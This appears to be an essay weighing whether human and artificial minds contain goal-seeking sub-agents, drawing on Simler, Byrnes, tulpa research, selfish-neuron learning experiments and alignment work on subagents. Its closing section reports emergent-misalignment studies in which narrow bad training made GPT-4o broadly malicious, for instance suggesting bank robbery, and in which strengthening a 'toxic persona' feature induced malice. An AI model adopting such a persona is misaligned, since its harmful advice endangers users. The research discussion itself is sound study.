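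*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* reports a randomised trial in which 345 participants received their usual treatment, either alone or with a brief or extended version of the therapy. At 16 weeks, the brief version had lowered distress by 1.05 points more than usual treatment alone, and the extended version by 1.60. By 28 weeks, the differences had fallen to 0.62 and 1.06, and neither was statistically significant.

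So it can help to address a voice as an agent, at least for a while. But the comparison group didn't get extra time with a therapist, so the trial can't show that addressing the voice was what helped. Even if it was, that wouldn't prove the voice is an agent, because a patient could benefit from becoming less afraid of it.

Simler is wrong, though, to say that exorcism has no major side effects. Anneliese Michel, a German student diagnosed with epilepsy, died of malnutrition in 1976 after months of exorcisms, and a court convicted her parents and two priests of negligent homicide.

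### A new model instead of a new agent

Byrnes offers the main rival account of all these cases. The brain builds simplified models of the world and of itself. In most readers' self-model, an "Active Self" causes their deliberate thoughts and actions. Byrnes thinks nothing in the brain really corresponds to this Active Self. It is a way of making sense of what the brain does, and some people's brains use a different one. The same words in a person's head can seem like their own thought or a message from a god, depending on what the brain takes to be the cause.

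Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* compares this to the silhouette of a spinning dancer, which can suddenly seem to reverse direction even though the image hasn't changed. In a trance, the model flips and a hypnotist or spirit seems to be in control. In dissociative identity disorder, the brain has several Active Selves in its model and switches between them.

In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes argues that people's motives change much less than their experience does. A hypnotised man obeys for much the same reasons that people follow anyone they admire and trust. If someone thinks "this sucks, I'm leaving" and leaves, nobody says he obeyed a voice, and Byrnes sees no deep difference between that case and one where the words seem to come from a god.

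Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Sentient companions predicted and modeled into existence*, explains tulpas in more detail. He thinks imagining a person uses much the same brain processes as perceiving one, so the systems that normally model other people start to model the tulpa and predict what it would do next. The host experiences each prediction as the tulpa's action and responds to it, which leads to another prediction. After enough practice, the loop keeps itself going. The tulpa can surprise its host because the brain infers a hidden motive for the tulpa's behaviour, then predicts what else someone with that motive would do.

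In his slides, Sotala supports this with a study of 50 writers, 92% of whom had felt to some degree that a character acted independently. He also thinks tulpas are probably not a form of schizophrenia. Of 141 tulpamancers in research by the anthropologist Samuel Veissière, 24 said they had been diagnosed with a mental illness. Davies adds that characters tend to become independent only after about 30,000 words and minor ones rarely do. He compares this to typing, which at first takes attention to every finger and later seems to happen by itself.

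Sotala doesn't cite Simler in the abstract or the slides. Byrnes recommends Simler's writing on Jaynes in a footnote. Neither account relies on selfish neurons, but Sotala's is easier to reconcile with Simler's. Sotala describes a tulpa as a working model of a person that produces its own replies, which could count as an agent under Simler's loose definition. Byrnes's account leaves much less for a second agent to do.

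### Telling the accounts apart

Under Simler's definition, a voice counts as an agent only if describing it as one helps explain what it does. If Byrnes is right, anyone who knows what a man wants and fears can predict what his god will tell him, and assuming that the god has its own goals doesn't improve the prediction. Voices that torment people are the hardest cases for Byrnes, because they say things nobody would want to hear. He can reply that fear shapes thoughts as much as desire does. But if a voice pursued the same aim for years while the hearer's fears and wishes changed, treating it as an agent would predict its behavior better.

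Memory offers a sharper test, because if two agents keep separate memories, one should have to guess at what the other has learned. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues (2006) gave a recognition test to patients with dissociative identity disorder who reported amnesia between identities. The patients scored worse than they would have by guessing, so they must have had some access to the right answers. This is strong evidence against separate stores of memory, and it fits Simler's own doubts about the disorder. Byrnes suggests that the memory begins to surface but clashes with the active identity, so the right answer feels wrong.

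Researchers could also test whether a tulpa and its host can work at the same time. The host might read a difficult passage aloud while the tulpa adds up a list of numbers, and the pair would have to outperform equally practised people who do both tasks without a tulpa. They should succeed if the tulpa has its own neurons, like the second head of a snake, but probably not if it is the loop Sotala describes, which needs the host's attention at every turn.

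## Can goals arise inside artificial systems in the same way?

In his essay on Melting Asphalt, Simler expects computers to be less suited to agents than brains are, because a computer's parts never have to compete for energy. He thinks this is also partly why computers adapt less well. He accepts that a computer could support an agent, but says it isn't "particularly hospitable" to one. He doesn't seem to have published anything substantial about AI since.

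By late 2026, AI agents built on large language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Such an agent splits the job into steps, runs its own code, reads the error messages and tries something else when a step fails. Asking what would finish the job is a far more useful way to predict what it will do next than tracing billions of multiplications. That makes it an agent by Simler's definition. Since nothing in the hardware competes to survive, agency doesn't require selfish parts.

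*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting behaviour as agency only if the objective behind it belongs to the system itself. None of the experiments it describes could show this for a deceptive language model. The instructions in the prompt are often enough to explain what the model did. But Simler can't use this standard, because he counts the conscience as an agent even though its goals come from parents and teachers.

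Simler could still be right that selfish parts make agents easier to grow. A child develops a self after hearing far fewer words than a language model needs in training. But brains differ from computers in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that selfish neurons are the reason. Simler's metaphor of rich soil could also fit language models, since they learned from text by people who had goals, but the soil would then be the training data rather than the parts of the machine.

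### From selfish parts to a purposeful whole

Simler's argument also depends on the agency of neurons carrying over to the larger systems they form. The game of matching pennies shows why it might not. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each player has a goal, but the pair has none, because whatever one wins the other loses. Treating the pair as a single agent wouldn't help predict which coins they will show.

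Now suppose that both players win a pound whenever the coins match. They will soon settle on the same side and behave like one agent with one goal, though they are as selfish as before. As with Balduzzi's model neurons, whether they serve a common goal depends on the rewards.

### Giving each artificial neuron its own reward

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before Dennett. Harry Klopf suggested in 1972 that each neuron seeks its own pleasure. Some early learning programs removed units with weak outgoing connections and put new, random units in their place, much like letting unemployed neurons die.

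In *Giving Up Control*, Ott (2020) proposed building whole networks out of self-interested learners. Engineers usually train a network by calculating how each connection contributed to the network's errors and adjusting the connections accordingly. Ott thinks intelligence should instead emerge from neurons that follow their own interests. Each of his artificial neurons receives signals from its neighbours, decides whether to fire, and gradually learns which decisions earn it the most reward.

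Every neuron gets a reward when the network does well at its task. Ott added four local rewards based on what he took to be the needs of real neurons. A neuron gets a reward for firing, for helping to keep the number of active neurons near a target, and for firing just before the neuron it signals to fires. It loses reward if it is always active or always silent.

He tested these rewards on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A network passed once its average score over a hundred attempts reached 300, and Ott stopped any run that hadn't passed after 20,000 attempts. He repeated each version ten times. The table gives the average number of attempts:

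| Rewards | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 7,691 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| All rewards | 1,480 | 1,910 | 4,824 |
| Local rewards for 1,000 attempts, then all | 1,275 | 3,718 | 4,419 |

With only the task reward, the deeper networks never passed. They had the same problem as Simler's villagers, since a neuron that contributed nothing got the same reward as one that did all the work. The local rewards helped a lot, but it isn't clear that competition was the reason. Local rewards also stop a network from getting stuck with every neuron firing or every neuron silent, and any sensible rule for spreading the work might do the same.

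Ott calls the results "very preliminary", and he didn't compare them with ordinary training. Each of his neurons is itself a small deep network, so the experiment provides little evidence about what simple selfish parts can do.

Chung (2020), in *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, went further with a simpler reward. Units that send signals to other units try to strengthen their own outgoing connections:

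reward = sum over outgoing connections of (strength × latest change in strength)

For example, suppose a unit has two outgoing connections, with strengths 2 and 1. If the first grows by 0.1 and the second shrinks by 0.05, the unit receives a reward of 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.15. This reward works because units further along strengthen their connections to useful signals and weaken their connections to noise, so a unit has to send useful signals to gain influence.

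Chung proved that such units approximately serve the network's goal. The possible error grows with the square of the strength of a unit's outgoing connections, so the most influential units are the most likely to diverge from that goal. To counter this, Chung penalized strong connections, which gives units a limited supply of influence to compete for. The penalty improved learning when it was small.

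On CartPole, Chung's selfish units scored 390 on average. Units that all received the same reward scored 164, and a network with ordinary training scored 412. On a simulated spacecraft landing task, the selfish units scored 111 and the network with ordinary training scored 72. So a network of selfish parts can learn about as well as a normal one, but these results give little reason to think it learns more easily. The experiments also don't test whether anything like a craving or a second self would form inside it.

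Other researchers have continued to study networks of individual learners. In *Training spiking neural networks using reinforcement learning* (2020), neurons learn from a broadcast signal modelled on dopamine, one of the chemicals that Dennett thinks real neurons work to get. Later papers include *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (2023) and *Coagent Networks* (2023).

### Committees inside one mind

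Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have their own debate about agents inside agents. The question matters because an AI that learns what a person wants may need to know whether that person has one set of wants or several. Their work doesn't build on Simler's essay. The closest link is *Sequence introduction*, in which Sotala plans to connect multi-agent models of the mind with the self-deception described in *The Elephant in the Brain*.

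John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) begins with someone choosing a pizza. She would trade a plain pizza for one with pepperoni or mushrooms, and either of those for a pizza with both. But she won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

No single score for each pizza can explain this. If pepperoni scored higher, she would give up mushrooms for it, and if the scores were equal, she wouldn't mind swapping back and forth. Her choices do make sense if a committee of two makes them. One member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and either can veto a swap:

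| Swap | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to pepperoni | Gains | No change | Accept |
| Pepperoni to mushroom | Loses | Gains | Refuse |
| Mushroom to pepperoni | Gains | Loses | Refuse |
| Pepperoni to both | No change | Gains | Accept |

She may end up with different things depending on what she is offered first, but nobody can lead her through a circle of trades that leaves her worse off. Wentworth shows that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't go in circles, as long as the number of options is finite. Similarly, even if every trader in a market has a clear goal, the market as a whole generally can't be described as maximising one thing, because its choices depend on who holds the wealth.

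Wentworth suspects that people are committees too, and bets that a complete brain scan would show something more like several negotiating agents than one. But his proof shows only that a committee is a possible description. A woman whose only rule was never to give up a topping she already had would make the same choices as the committee. The committee model also fits addiction badly, because a veto keeps things as they are, while Simler's smoker keeps lighting up. One commenter suggests that people with weak self-control are more like a tug-of-war between groups of subagents.

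Wentworth later questioned how long such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members could often gain by making contracts with each other in advance, and would then behave more like a single agent.

*Selection processes for subagents*, a 2022 post, lists five possible pressures that might lead a brain or an artificial network to develop separate agents. An animal that may suddenly have to fight or flee could benefit from having separate planners prepare for both at once. Training might produce several small circuits with one goal each more easily than a large circuit that balances them all. An animal that always needs food but only sometimes meets predators might develop one system for eating and another for hiding. An internal critic could catch mistakes. And a brain that predicts other people by simulating them might start to act on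 the simulations, which is rather like Sotala's account of tulpas.

All five explanations start from what the whole system has to do, so they would work equally well if its parts had no goals of their own. They therefore compete with Simler's explanation, even though they lead to a similar picture of the mind. The post proposes a test in which only the last layer of a network receives information about which of two strategies is needed. If the pressure towards parallel planning is real, the earlier layers should contain two planners. For now these are only hypotheses, and the post leaves open whether human subagents exist, or whether the concept even "carves reality at the joints".

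Jan Kulveit, whom Filan interviewed in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), leads a research group that studies systems of people and AIs. He wants a mathematical theory of what he calls hierarchical agency, meaning agents composed of other agents. Like Simler, he uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide what counts as an agent. He points out that the larger agent may be weaker than its members. A university's tea appreciation society has its own goals but very little power, much like the self that Travers compares to a prime minister.

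Kulveit wants the theory to describe every level with the same kind of mathematical object, while letting levels have different beliefs and goals. It could then describe a company in conflict with its departments, or an AI whose training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be harmless. He compares the current state of the field to the study of strategy before game theory. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only five to ten people work full-time on this and related ideas. Kulveit is still looking for a theory of the step that Simler thinks happens almost automatically in a brain.

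One critic replied that several agents are a very poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. He thinks you can describe a mind that way, but that the description isn't very useful. He expects the components of advanced AI to have different abilities and tendencies, but not to be much like agents either. Kulveit replied that he expects the first human-level AI to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is.

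This objection is serious for Simler because usefulness is his only test of agency. To answer it, someone would have to find a part that keeps pursuing its own aim in new situations, including when this harms the rest of the system.

### Voices and characters in language models

Researchers can look for such a part more easily in a language model than in a brain, because they can read and change a network's internal activity as it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds almost no studies of what happens inside models working as agents. But two experiments on language models in simpler settings have found parts that seem surprisingly like people.

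Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two of these models and four ordinary ones, then used another language model to look for signs of conversation in the reasoning. The reasoning models' text was much more likely to contain self-directed questions, changes of perspective and disagreement with what came just before. When one reasoning model rewrote a sentence about hatred, the judging model counted seven voices in its reasoning, including one that objected to words that weren't in the original.

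The researchers then used a tool that separates a network's activity into thousands of patterns, called features, each of which tends to appear with a particular kind of text. They chose a feature linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it in a smaller model. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles, such as using 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and its reasoning became more like a conversation. Weakening the feature reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

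In another experiment, the team rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format. It began to question and contradict itself anyway, and by training step 120 its reasoning seemed to contain two characters who called themselves "we".

This is good evidence that something like an argument helps these models reason, but the voices don't seem to have goals of their own. Training rewards the final answer, and the voice that makes a mistake and the voice that objects to it both contribute to that answer. The number of voices is also uncertain. Kim's team tested the judging model on transcripts of real debates, where it matched 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. That test doesn't show that the model would find only one voice in a mathematician's rough notes, which are also full of questions and corrections. Kim and colleagues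 decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied something closer to a second self in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance. When they tested it on 44 unrelated prompts, the model had become broadly malicious. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

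To find the cause, the team compared the model's activity before and after training across 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, changed the strength of each, and kept the ten that most affected malicious answers. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Wang and colleagues think that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that the bad examples strengthened its imitation of one of them.

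Later work mostly supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models, and strengthening one feature produced malicious answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant patterns before any harmful training.

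*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while preserving that ability. If the model still turned malicious, losing that ability couldn't be the whole cause.

Even if Wang's team is right, a toxic persona is much less of an agent than Simler's inner addict. It changes how the model answers, but nobody has shown it scheming to stay in control or pursuing its own aim from one conversation to the next. Just 120 examples of correct code reduced the malicious answers to 0.1%. The toxic persona made the model recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, whereas a feature linked to sarcasm could make it give false answers. Neither experiment shows that these separable patterns of behaviour have separate goals.
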